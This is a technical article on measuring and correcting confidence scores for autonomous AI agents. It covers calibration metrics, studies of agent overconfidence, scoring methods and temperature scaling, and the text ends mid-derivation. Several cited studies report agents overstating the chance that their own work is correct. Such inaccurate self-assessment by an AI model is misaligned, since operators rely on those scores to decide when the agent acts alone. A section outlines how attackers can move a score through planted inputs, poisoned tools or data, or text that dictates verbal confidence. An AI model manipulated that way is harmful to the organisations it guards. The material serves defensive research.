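# Calibrated confidence for autonomous agents under adversarial manipulation, and what no confidence score can achieve

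## What a confidence score says and how it can be wrong

An autonomous agent is a computer system that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person approving each one. Many of today's agents run on a language model, which plans the steps, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, and reads the results. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability that an answer, an action or a whole task is right. Operators use the score to decide when the agent may act alone. If the score falls below a threshold, the agent abstains, which means it hands the case to a person or to a safe default. Statisticians worked out how to judge such scores long before language models existed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces the main ideas to papers published between 1950 and 1983.

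Suppose a security agent watches a company's computers. When it sees signs of an intrusion, it may cut the affected machine off from the network on its own if its confidence that the machine is compromised exceeds 0.9. Otherwise it wakes an analyst. If it waits too long, the intruder spreads. If it isolates a healthy machine, somebody loses a day's work or a service goes down.

Products of roughly this kind exist. In May 2026 Microsoft began previewing automatic isolation of computers in Defender, its security software (CSO Online, *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint*, 2026). The isolation lifts by itself after a set period, and staff can end it sooner (iTnews, *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*). The trigger is "high confidence", which Microsoft's documentation defines by a detector's precision, the share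 of its alarms that turn out to be real. The documentation says the company keeps this at 99% or higher on production data. That percentage describes a detector's alarms as a whole. The imagined agent is more ambitious because it attaches a separate number to each machine.

If an agent is 0.9 confident that a machine is compromised, checking that one machine can't prove the score wrong, because either outcome is consistent with 0.9. The score can only be tested over many machines, where nine in ten of those scored 0.9 should turn out to be compromised. When an agent is in the middle of a long task, its score usually concerns a later event. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) treats the score such an agent needs as a forecast of whether the current attempt will eventually succeed.

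### Measuring a score

Calibration is the property just described. Write $c$ for the score and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A score is calibrated if

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p) = p$$

for every value $p$ that the score takes. Discrimination is a different property: how well the score separates the right cases from the wrong ones. Three measures cover most of what researchers publish about the two, and one small experiment shows all three at work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, to put a probability on each, and then to try. After an audit 87 conjectures remained. The model's average stated probability was 0.617, and it solved 9 of them, or 10.3%.

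Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy. The calculation groups cases into bands of similar score, then averages the gap between mean score and success rate in each band, weighted by the number of cases in the band. An ECE of zero means that the mean score equals the success rate in every band. In this experiment, the lowest band had 42 conjectures with a mean score of 0.525, and the model solved 4.8% of them, a gap of 0.477. The model was overconfident in the other four bands too, and its ECE was 0.513.

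AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving them all would not change the AUROC. Here it was 0.714. That figure is rough because there were only nine successes, some of them on linked problems, but it suggests that the ranking is informative. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it scored 0.75 or higher, and 5 of the other 70.

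The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence score and outcome, so lower is better. Khaitan and colleagues report 0.351. A forecaster who answered 0.5 every time would have got 0.25. One who knew the overall success rate and answered 0.103 every time would have got about 0.093, but identical scores would not have helped a mathematician choose a problem.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands. Errors inside a band can also cancel. Suppose that half the cases in a band score 0.81 and are right 89% of the time, while the other half score 0.89 and are right 81% of the time. The average score and the accuracy are both 85%, so the band's gap is zero, even though the higher-scored cases are right less often. The Brier score needs no bands, and it rewards honest scores. If the true probability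 is $q$ and the score is $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$, which is smallest when $p=q$. But it mixes calibration and discrimination in one number.

The mixture comes apart again. Group the cases by score, so that group $k$ has $n_k$ cases, a score $c_k$ and a success rate $\bar y_k$, and let $\bar y$ be the success rate over all $N$ cases. Then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

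Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so it is zero for a calibrated score. Resolution measures how well the score separates cases into groups with different success rates, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate.

A confidence score can be calibrated without being very useful. For example, if an agent is right in 70% of its cases, a score that assigns 0.7 to every case is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't separate the cases where the agent is more reliable from the rest. Its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$, all of it from the uncertainty term. A better score assigns 0.9 to the half of the cases where the agent is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 to the other half, where it is right 50% of the time. This score is also calibrated, but its resolution is 0.04, which lowers its Brier score to 0.17. A third score separates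 the same two halves but is overconfident on both, assigning 0.99 and 0.92. The last column of the table shows what would happen under each score if the agent acted alone whenever the score was above 0.8.

| Score for the two halves | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Cases above a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 | half, of which 90% are right |
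| 0.99 and 0.92 | 0.255 | 0.26 | 0.74 | all, of which 70% are right |

The exaggerated score has the worst Brier score of the three, yet it holds exactly as much information as the best one. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent again acts on the correct half, but nobody could know to choose 0.95 without a record of past outcomes. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* makes the same distinction with similar examples: discrimination determines how good decisions on individual cases can be, while calibration lets an operator predict average performance, and set a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is, without first collecting outcomes.

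### Groups, single cases and changed populations

Calibration is an average over every case that receives the same score. Suppose that half the machines scored 0.9 are office laptops, where the agent is right 99% of the time, and half are servers, where it is right 81% of the time. The score is calibrated for the whole group, but it is too low for every laptop and too high for every server. Two calibrated scores for the same machine can also differ, as the 0.7 and the 0.9 in the table do. Jessica Hullman, writing on a statistics blog hosted at Columbia University, argues that doctors, who may have to defend a single decision, learn little from a model's calibration about whether its prediction was the best available for that patient. She adds that some algorithms, for instance by adding noise to their predictions, reach calibration even when an opponent picks the outcomes to make them fail.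 A forecaster can apparently get the long-run averages right by carefully tracking past results, with no insight into the next case.

Hullman also objects to the stronger claim that calibration is enough for a good decision. That claim holds for someone who knows nothing except the score, but an analyst who knows that the company has hired people to test its defences on this machine this week has a reason to disregard the 0.9.

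A score that is calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. Suppose that out of every 100 machines an agent scores at 0.9, 90 are compromised and 10 are false alarms. The company then installs a backup program whose behaviour resembles data theft, and the false alarms rise to 60 while the number of real intrusions stays the same. Now only 90 of the 150 machines scored at 0.9 are compromised, so the correct score would be 0.6, although the agent hasn't changed. A commenter on Hullman's post similarly points out that weather forecasts calibrated over a whole year need not be calibrated in December. ICLR Blogposts calls keeping calibration through such shifts an open problem.

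Agents create distribution shifts of their own. Lin and colleagues note that a score read at step 40 of a task covers only the attempts that lasted 40 steps, a smaller group that differs from the one that started. In their experiments, pooling scores from all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the attempts. They therefore want calibration checked separately at each step.

### Three ways a score fails

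A score can simply be wrong on ordinary cases, with no adversary anywhere near. This is common among agents. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then had the same models review the finished work and estimate the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, and 35% was true. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Newer models and other tasks give the same picture with gaps of varying size:

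- On command-line tasks, *Blind Spots* (2026) found every tested model too optimistic before it started, by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.
- Halfway through the long tasks in *Last Step Matters* (2026), mean confidence was 77% and the success rate 31%.
- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to calibrated on clean evidence and was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

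Raw scores aren't always this bad. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached a Brier score of 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. But five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Short questions with fixed options are also much easier for a model than an hour of programming.

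It is less clear why agents overrate themselves. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent already committed to an action tends to justify it rather than criticise it. The same paper concludes that such scores can rank cases but cannot serve as probabilities until they are corrected against outcomes. Correction may still leave the scores uninformative. When Kaddour and colleagues applied a standard correction to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the original estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, barely above chance, and a correction that keeps the cases in order cannot raise it. Most of the corrected scores must therefore be near the 35% base rate. An agent with a threshold of 0.9 would then hardly ever act, which is probably the right result for that agent.

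Manipulation is a separate kind of failure, because someone chooses the cases in order to move the score. CSO Online describes a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In a test network with 18 user accounts, he staged activity that met Defender's confidence thresholds, and its automatic response disabled all 18, including the local domain administrator's. This was one small test, and Microsoft declined to comment on it; the company recommends leaving the feature on. Administrators can exempt selected accounts and devices, but Microsoft's documentation advises against it because exemptions can weaken the protection. The detector was arguably right, since someone really was behaving like an intruder. Even so, a precision of 99% on production data reflects only the attackers who happened to be in those data, and presumably few of them were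 trying to trigger a detection.

The last kind of failure occurs when the evidence does not contain the answer, which can happen even with a good model and no adversary. ffrench-Constant and colleagues deliberately included such questions, for example about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Someone who has never seen the kiosk should state about 25% confidence, and the better models did. They were right more often than that, perhaps because the options carried hints. The same problem is common in security work. Microsoft describes an attack on the company QNET in which the intruder fetched malicious code with a legitimate Windows tool. If an agent has only a log entry showing that the tool ran, it cannot tell an intruder from an administrator, and the best possible score is the share of such entries that come from intruders. A score of 0.95 there would be false precision,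 whichever method produced it. A later section derives this limit for evidence in general.

These three problems need different remedies, but an operator can't tell from a single bad outcome which one caused it. If the agent isolates a healthy machine at 0.95 confidence, the score may have been too high for machines of that kind, an attacker may have raised it, or the agent may have lacked the one record that would have shown the machine was healthy. The score may also have been calibrated, because about five in a hundred decisions at that score are still expected to be wrong.

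### What an attacker may be able to touch

How far someone can move a score depends on what they can reach. There are four places.

- The agent's input, meaning the request, file or message that it judges. Anyone who can send the company an email can write part of what its agent reads.
- The agent's tools and sensors, including search results, document stores, log collectors and other agents. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search and similar tools make agents overconfident even when nobody is attacking, because the agents trust noisy results too readily. An attacker who can plant a page among those results exploits a weakness that already exists. Lin and colleagues describe a related danger among agents that work together: one that accepts another's confident claim takes on the uncertainty behind it, often without knowing where the claim came from.
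- The training data, both the examples that shaped the model and the past outcomes that the operator uses to correct its score.
- The score itself. Verbal confidence, a number that a language model states in its own output, is only text, and other text in the model's input can try to dictate it. Where one program computes the score and another compares it with the threshold, an intruder who gets between them can replace the number outright.

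Attackers may have reason to raise or lower an agent's confidence score. Raising it makes the agent act when it shouldn't, as in Enriquez's test. Lowering it keeps the agent from isolating a machine that the intruder already holds. If the attacker can lower the scores for many machines at once, analysts also receive more cases than they can read.

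## Choosing what the score predicts and where it is read from

The designer of an agent has to choose which event's probability the score gives. Suppose the security agent, halfway through an investigation, is about to search a machine's login records. The score could give the probability that this search is a sensible next step, or that the agent's verdict on the machine will be right. It could also give the probability that the whole task succeeds, meaning that the intruder is off the network at the end and every healthy machine is still connected. These probabilities can differ widely. The search may be exactly what an experienced analyst would do, even if the task is nearly hopeless because the intruder has wiped the records.

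The case that *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* makes for forecasting the eventual success of the whole attempt rests on labels. A long task usually allows many routes, so several actions may be reasonable at the same point, and nobody can say which one was correct. The outcome of the attempt is something an observer can check. If $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen and done up to step $t$, and $Y$ is 1 when the attempt succeeds, the score at that step should satisfy

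$$c_t \approx \Pr(Y=1 \mid h_t).$$

An operator needs this number when deciding whether to let the agent carry on or wake an analyst. It is less suited to judging a single drastic action, because an attempt can succeed despite a reckless step. A separate score for each such action seems worth having before the agent deletes or isolates anything.

An agent's confidence can also be low because the request is incomplete. If a user asks for "a shirt" without giving a size, even an agent that is good at shopping may be unsure what to buy. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* therefore has the agent give separate scores for its confidence in the next action and its doubt that the request is complete. When the doubt passes a threshold, the agent asks the user a question. The test used household tasks, half of them with details deliberately left out. Averaged over five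 models, using two scores raised F1, which penalises both missed and needless questions, by 73% compared with using a single confidence score.

### What a pooled result can hide

The simplest way to test a step-by-step score is to label every step with the outcome of its attempt and compute one AUROC over all the steps together. This AUROC can be high for reasons that have little to do with how well the score predicts outcomes in advance.

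A score can appear to predict success well just by tracking step depth. In ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, the agent in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* succeeded in about 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, so failed attempts ran about four times as long on average. A late step therefore almost always comes from a failure, and a rule that simply scores earlier steps higher will appear accurate. On recorded runs, a predictor using only step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 in ALFWorld, 0.86 in TextWorld (a text adventure) and 0.80 in WebShop (a simulated online shop). The confidence scores of an agent trained to forecast its own success reached 0.68, 0.72 and 0.85. With the part that depth and length could explain removed, those scores still reached 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so they contained some information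 beyond step number and output length.

Task difficulty is the other reason. A score can do well just by separating easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good attempt at a task from a bad one. The paper handles this by computing the AUROC in four ways:

- Pooled: any step of a success against any step of a failure.
- Between tasks: each task's average confidence, so that only difficulty matters.
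- Within a task: successful against failed attempts at the same task, which cancels difficulty.
- Within a task and at the same step number, which cancels depth as well.

Over the first three steps in ALFWorld, the untrained agent had an AUROC of 0.69 pooled, 0.83 between tasks and 0.61 within a task. The within-task figure has a wide 95% interval, from 0.52 to 0.70, because only 20 tasks had both a success and a failure. Training raised the pooled figure, but it brought no detectable within-task gain in ALFWorld and only some in the first few steps in TextWorld. These results come from a model with 7 billion parameters, and larger agents may do better. An operator can use a score that separates tasks to decide which jobs not to delegate, but stopping an attempt that has started to go wrong requires a score that works within a task, and there is little evidence for that.

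### Asking the model for a number

Verbal confidence is the easiest score to get. It takes a few extra tokens and works even when the provider returns only text. The agent can rate itself, or a separate model can rate the finished trajectory.

How overconfident such scores are depends on how hard the questions are. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy was 79%. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. The researchers calculated the true probability from American life tables. For a margin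 of one year, the models gave a probability of 34%, while the true probability was about 10%.

Psychologists have found the same pattern in people. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating stated confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, which therefore changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. This also explains how a self-reported score can rank cases usefully without being an accurate probability. For example, a model might succeed on 90%, 70%, 40% and 10% of four kinds of task while stating confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.75. These scores rank the tasks correctly, but the model succeeds only 10% of the time when it states 0.75.

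Stated numbers also cluster on a few values, which damages the ranking because a threshold can't separate two machines with the same score. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B for 960 probabilities. They got eight distinct values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.95 or 0.05.

Tools change verbal confidence, and whether they raise or lower it seems to depend on the tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs code the model writes and returns the result. The experiment used three versions of the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: one without tools, one with tools and a prompt explaining them, and one with tools and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in how to use them. The researchers averaged the stated confidence over only the questions that all three versions got wrong.

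| Questions | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search: NQ | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search: HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code: AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code: AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code: MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model surer of its wrong answers, although it also raised accuracy on NQ, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 15.5% to 43.1%. The code interpreter made the model less sure of its wrong answers, though its confidence in them was still very high, at 0.87. The paper attributes the difference to search results being noisy, whereas code gives definite feedback and may fail. That is plausible, but the search questions were about facts and the code questions were about mathematics, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the subject.

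The paper groups database queries with the code interpreter as tools that verify. I would not rely on that grouping for a security agent, because a query over login records runs exactly as written, but its result is only as complete as the records.

### Token probabilities and repeated samples

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word, and it assigns a probability to each token it could write next. These probabilities exist before anyone asks for a confidence score, so reading them costs almost nothing. The usual score for an action of $m$ tokens with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_m$ is their geometric mean,

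$$\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p_i\Big).$$

Without the division by $m$, any long action would score close to zero. Most commercial providers don't disclose token probabilities, so a researcher can run a second, open model, called a surrogate, over the same text and use its probabilities instead.

Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, and a routine command can be highly predictable but wrong. Retraining the model also shifts the signal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a score based on how concentrated the token probabilities were beat the untrained agent's verbal confidence in all three environments. After training, the probabilities became much more concentrated everywhere, and the score's AUROC fell to 0.40 in TextWorld and 0.43 in WebShop, which is worse than chance.

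Another approach is to sample several times and use the share of samples that agree. For an agent, this can mean running the whole task again, which multiplies the compute by the number of runs. It may also be impossible, because an agent that has already isolated a machine can't start over from the same state. A variant that takes less compute is to keep the one trajectory and ask a model several times whether it succeeded. With both methods, samples from one model tend to share its mistakes, and ten samples that agree on the same wrong answer give a score of 1.

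### Features of the trajectory

Instead of taking one number from the end of a run, a designer can look at how the token probabilities behaved throughout. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, call their version Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). It computes 48 features from the token probabilities of all the steps. Some describe how confidence changes from step to step, and others how much it fluctuates within a step. A third group covers the opening and closing steps, and the rest record plain facts such as the number of steps. A logistic model then turns the feature vector $x$ into a score,

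$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top x+b)}},$$

with weights $w$ and $b$ fitted to past runs whose outcomes are known. The version called HTC-Reduced sets most of the weights to zero. A model this simple can learn from a few hundred runs. In tests with 100 to 400 of them, neural networks did worse and varied more.

On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, HTC-Reduced had an ECE of 0.068, against 0.121 for verbal confidence. The figures were 0.102 and 0.454 on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and 0.031 and 0.656 on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam. These gaps somewhat overstate HTC's advantage, because HTC, unlike the verbal scores, learned from outcomes. A fairer comparison is with the last step's token probability after a one-parameter correction that also uses outcomes. Its ECE was quite close to HTC's on SimpleQA (0.071) and GPQA (0.139), but much higher on Humanity's Last Exam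 (0.436). HTC-Reduced's gains over verbal confidence in discrimination are smaller than its gains in ECE. Its AUROC was 0.752, 0.706 and 0.644 on the three sets, against 0.655, 0.593 and 0.614 for verbal confidence.

HTC needs token probabilities and labelled runs, and the labels are imperfect. Zhang and colleagues had another model judge success, and it agreed with human experts 90 to 95% of the time. The fitted model also transfers poorly between some kinds of task. Weights learned on SimpleQA worked well on HotpotQA, another set of factual questions, with an ECE of 0.070, but on GPQA the ECE was between 0.30 and 0.44, depending on the version. Weights from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, gave an ECE of 0.46 to 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Pooling seven datasets helped. On GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that was not in its training data, the pooled model had an ECE of 0.118,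 better than the 0.142 of a model fitted to GAIA itself, though its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686.

### Confidence reasoning graphs

In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) try to score a single finished trajectory from its text alone, without labelled runs. Their method borrows from safety engineering, where an assurance case supports a broad claim about a system with smaller claims and evidence. The method has four steps.

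1. A language model starts from the claim that the agent accomplished its task and splits it into smaller claims that must all hold. For a bug fix, these might be that the loop now covers every item and that nothing else broke.
2. The model searches the trajectory for evidence on each of the smallest claims and marks it as supporting the claim, undermining it, or leaving it unverified. A test suite that the agent gave up trying to run counts as unverified.
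3. In a separate call for each claim, a model states the probability that the claim holds, given that evidence.
4. The final score is the product of these probabilities.

Most of the caution comes from multiplying the scores of the individual claims. Ten claims at 0.95 each give about 0.60. In one example, an agent had to enrol an employee in health insurance. The individual claims about the enrolment scored between 0.93 and 0.96, but the final score was 0.58.

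The main comparison covered 2,094 trajectories from three agent models on three benchmarks: SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software), EnterpriseOps-Gym (office workflows with many tools) and SkillsBench (long tasks with written instructions supplied). The agents succeeded in 73%, 39% and 49% of cases. Qwen3.8-27B served as the outside judge for every method in the table. Each cell gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

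| Method | SWE-Bench Verified | EnterpriseOps-Gym | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.18 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 0.41 / 0.65 |
| Share of ten repeated judgments | 0.24 / 0.54 | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| Surrogate token probability | 0.10 / 0.47 | 0.22 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.46 |
| Confidence reasoning graph | 0.09 / 0.57 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.11 / 0.65 |

The graphs had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.13, compared with 0.18 to 0.49 for stated confidence. An estimate cost 4 to 7 cents, while producing the trajectory cost between 15 cents and about a dollar on average. The surrogate's ECE on SWE-Bench Verified was nearly as good, but its scores fell in a narrow range around 0.69, which happened to be close to the success rate, and they ranked the cases no better than chance. When the researchers read the score from the agent's first action instead of its last, the ECE rose from 0.10 to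 0.30.

Judging by AUROC, the graphs mostly lower the scores to a sensible level and hardly improve the ranking. Plain verbal confidence ranked better on SWE-Bench Verified and on trajectories from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. On the Claude Code trajectories, the graphs cut the ECE from 0.19 to 0.11, but their AUROC was 0.54, against 0.64 for verbal confidence. An experiment on separate development data also suggests that the gain comes from lowering the scores. Building the graph and then asking for a single overall number gave an ECE of 0.35, while scoring the claims one by one and multiplying the scores gave 0.10.

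Multiplying is correct only if the claims are independent given the trajectory, and King and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs meet this condition imperfectly. The product is too low if claims tend to hold or fail together, and too high if the judge is too generous on each claim. The good ECE may partly reflect these two errors cancelling, and results with a different judge make this more likely. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the graphs' ECE was 0.16 to 0.24, compared with 0.20 to 0.58 for the same judge's verbal confidence. The graphs were no worse on any benchmark and far better on two. But their average score on EnterpriseOps-Gym was 0.15, although 39% of the attempts had succeeded. An operator who changes the judge would need to recheck the scores.

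The graph has a practical advantage over a bare number such as a verbal score, because a person can see which claim lowered the graph's score. In one case, an agent tried to set a support case to a status that the system doesn't allow, got an error, and then corrected the status. The graph included the error but not the correction, so a successful attempt scored 0.08. An analyst who opened the graph could find the omission in a minute or so.

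### Typed decision models

All the methods so far start from a model that writes text. A typed decision model instead takes a description of the situation, a question and a list of permitted answers from a program, and returns a probability for each answer. For the security agent, the answers might be "intruder", "administrator" and "backup program". The program can ask several questions about the same situation at once and supply a new list of answers with each request.

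*Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of the release of Jev, a commercial model of this kind, on 15 September 2026. It traces the idea to older techniques, such as reading a language model's token probabilities for a few answer words and rescaling them to sum to 1. Several open models use this method. Laya, an open model built on the ModernBERT text encoder, instead places a marker token at each option and computes the option's score from the model's internal representation of that marker.

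Much less is known about Jev. Its maker, TypeSafe, publishes the interface, the limit of 255 options per question and the price of $0.042 per million input tokens. TypeSafe says Jev has a new architecture and is "neither small nor an LLM", and that its training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, aims at calibrated probabilities. Outsiders can't check these claims because the architecture, the training data and the reward are secret. The company claims response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, and most independent measurements fall between 150 and 450. It has published no results on public benchmarks.

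Independent researchers have measured Jev's outputs. Its probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never reached zero in 2.4 million answers, which makes them too coarse for very rare events. Identical requests sometimes get slightly different answers. Calibration also varies by task. In a study of road-crash reports, the probabilities implied that a typical feature was present in 4.8% of cases, while human readers found it in 2.7%. In tests on detecting misbehaviour by AI systems, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.047 when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median for a single benchmark was 0.168, because pooling cancelled errors in opposite directions. When Jev chose the wrong tool for an agent, its average confidence was still 0.778.

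It is also unclear whether the typed format helps. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 included no comparison with the token probabilities of an ordinary language model. Where researchers did compare them, the difference was small. Ren and colleagues, whose work Tang and Zheng review, trained the same base model both ways and got an AUROC of 0.972 for the typed version and 0.950 for the ordinary one. Both had an ECE of 0.050 after correction. The details of the readout may matter more for robustness. If the options are called "yes" and "no", a model may respond to those names rather than to the definitions attached to them. When Sun and colleagues tested this, Laya's answers flipped 76.9% of the time, compared with 19.5% for another open model that reads each option's whole name and definition. A later section covers deliberate attacks on these models.

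### Whether Jev's probabilities agree with each other

A program that acts on probabilities needs them to fit together. If the probability that a machine is compromised is 0.7, the probability that it is not compromised has to be 0.3. Calibration tests don't check this, because they usually ask each question in one form. Li and colleagues asked Jev about 160 short texts, each of which belonged to exactly one of three categories. For every category $k$ they asked whether the text belonged to it, with answer $s_k$, and whether it did not, with answer $n_k$. They also asked which of the three applied. Whatever the right category is, consistent answers must satisfy

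$$s_k+n_k=1 \quad\text{and}\quad s_1+s_2+s_3=1.$$

The probabilities a model gives to a statement and its negation should sum to 1. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average, and random variation between identical requests would account for only about 0.013 of that. Qwen3.8-27B's sums were off by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its first token. With the first-token reading, Qwen rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. Jev accepted both in 31 pairs and rejected both in one.

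Jev's three separate yes/no probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. That is 0.38 per category, where the average has to be one third, so Jev has a mild bias towards "yes". Its answers to the "which one applies" question always sum to 1, but they differed from the yes/no answers for the same category by 0.09 on average. Consistency is a weak test, since a model that gave every category one third would pass all these checks and be useless. The study was also small and used one wording per question, and another audit found that rephrasing a question moved Jev's answers about as much as negating it did.

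The mismatch between a statement and its negation matters less for an agent with a high threshold. It was largest in the middle of the scale and averaged 0.018 where Jev gave a statement at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. The gap between question formats is a bigger problem, because a security team that tunes its threshold on yes/no questions and later switches to a list of explanations may find that the agent isolates a different set of machines. TypeSafe advises customers not to carry a threshold from one format to the other.

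## Correcting the score against past outcomes

Most of the raw scores described so far are too high, some by 40 percentage points or more. An operator has to compare the scores with outcomes to learn how far off they are, and can then use the same comparison to correct them. The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect cases in which the agent gave a score and somebody later established the truth. For the security agent, these are machines on which an analyst has finished an investigation.
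2. Hold some of the cases back. Cases with a common cause, such as all the machines in one intrusion, should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the test will contain near-copies of the cases used for fitting.
3. Fit a correction to the rest. This is a function that takes the raw score and returns a new one.
4. Measure the corrected scores on the held-back cases, using the ECE and the Brier score.
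5. Repeat when conditions change, for example after a model update or when the company adds a new source of logs.

Almost any score can look calibrated if it is tested on the same cases used to correct it. For example, one simple correction replaces each score with the success rate of its band. On the cases that produced those success rates, the ECE is zero by construction, even if every band holds only three cases. The set of held-back cases also has to be fairly large. Even if a score of 0.9 is exactly right, the success rate across 100 cases with that score can fall anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

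### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a widely used correction with only one number to fit. It works on log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, and the log-odds are $\ln 19 = 2.94$. The method divides the log-odds by a temperature $T$ and converts the result back into a probability:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

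Dividing the log-odds of a 0.95 score by a temperature of 2 lowers them from 2.94 to 1.47, and the score to 0.81. Temperatures above 1 move scores towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them away from it. The operator picks the temperature that makes the past outcomes most probable. If an agent scored every case 0.95 and was right in 80% of them, that temperature is 2.12, which lowers the score to 0.80.

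In a two-way decision, the correction can't change the ranking, because dividing all log-odds by the same positive number keeps them in order. With a temperature of 2, machines scored 0.95 and 0.90 get 0.81 and 0.75. The ECE and the Brier score change, but the AUROC stays the same. With three or more options, the order can change, because the corrected top probability also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other options. For example, if one case has probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and another has 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probability to 0.46 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, so the second case ranks higher.

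Temperature scaling also can't change a score of 0.5 or move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73% when 35% of its work was correct, so they would need a correction that moves scores across 0.5. Platt scaling can do this because it adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them.

Even a fit with one parameter can go wrong. If every prediction in the fitting data happens to be correct, the best temperature tends to zero, and the corrected scores all go to 0 or 1. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) therefore put bounds on the temperature. They describe small typed decision models for a single organisation, such as a legal office that routes court letters to its units. Because they have far more synthetic letters than real ones, they pull the temperature fitted on the real letters towards the one fitted on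 the synthetic letters. When there are too few real letters to estimate the temperature reliably, they let the adjustment make the model less confident but never more.

### Why a reward for right answers produces overconfidence

The alternative is to train the model itself to give better probabilities. Most models that reason before they answer have gone through reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the evidence on a machine makes "intruder" the right answer 60% of the time and "administrator" the other 40%, and the model answers "intruder" with probability $p$. Its expected reward is

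$$0.6\,p+0.4\,(1-p)=0.4+0.2\,p,$$

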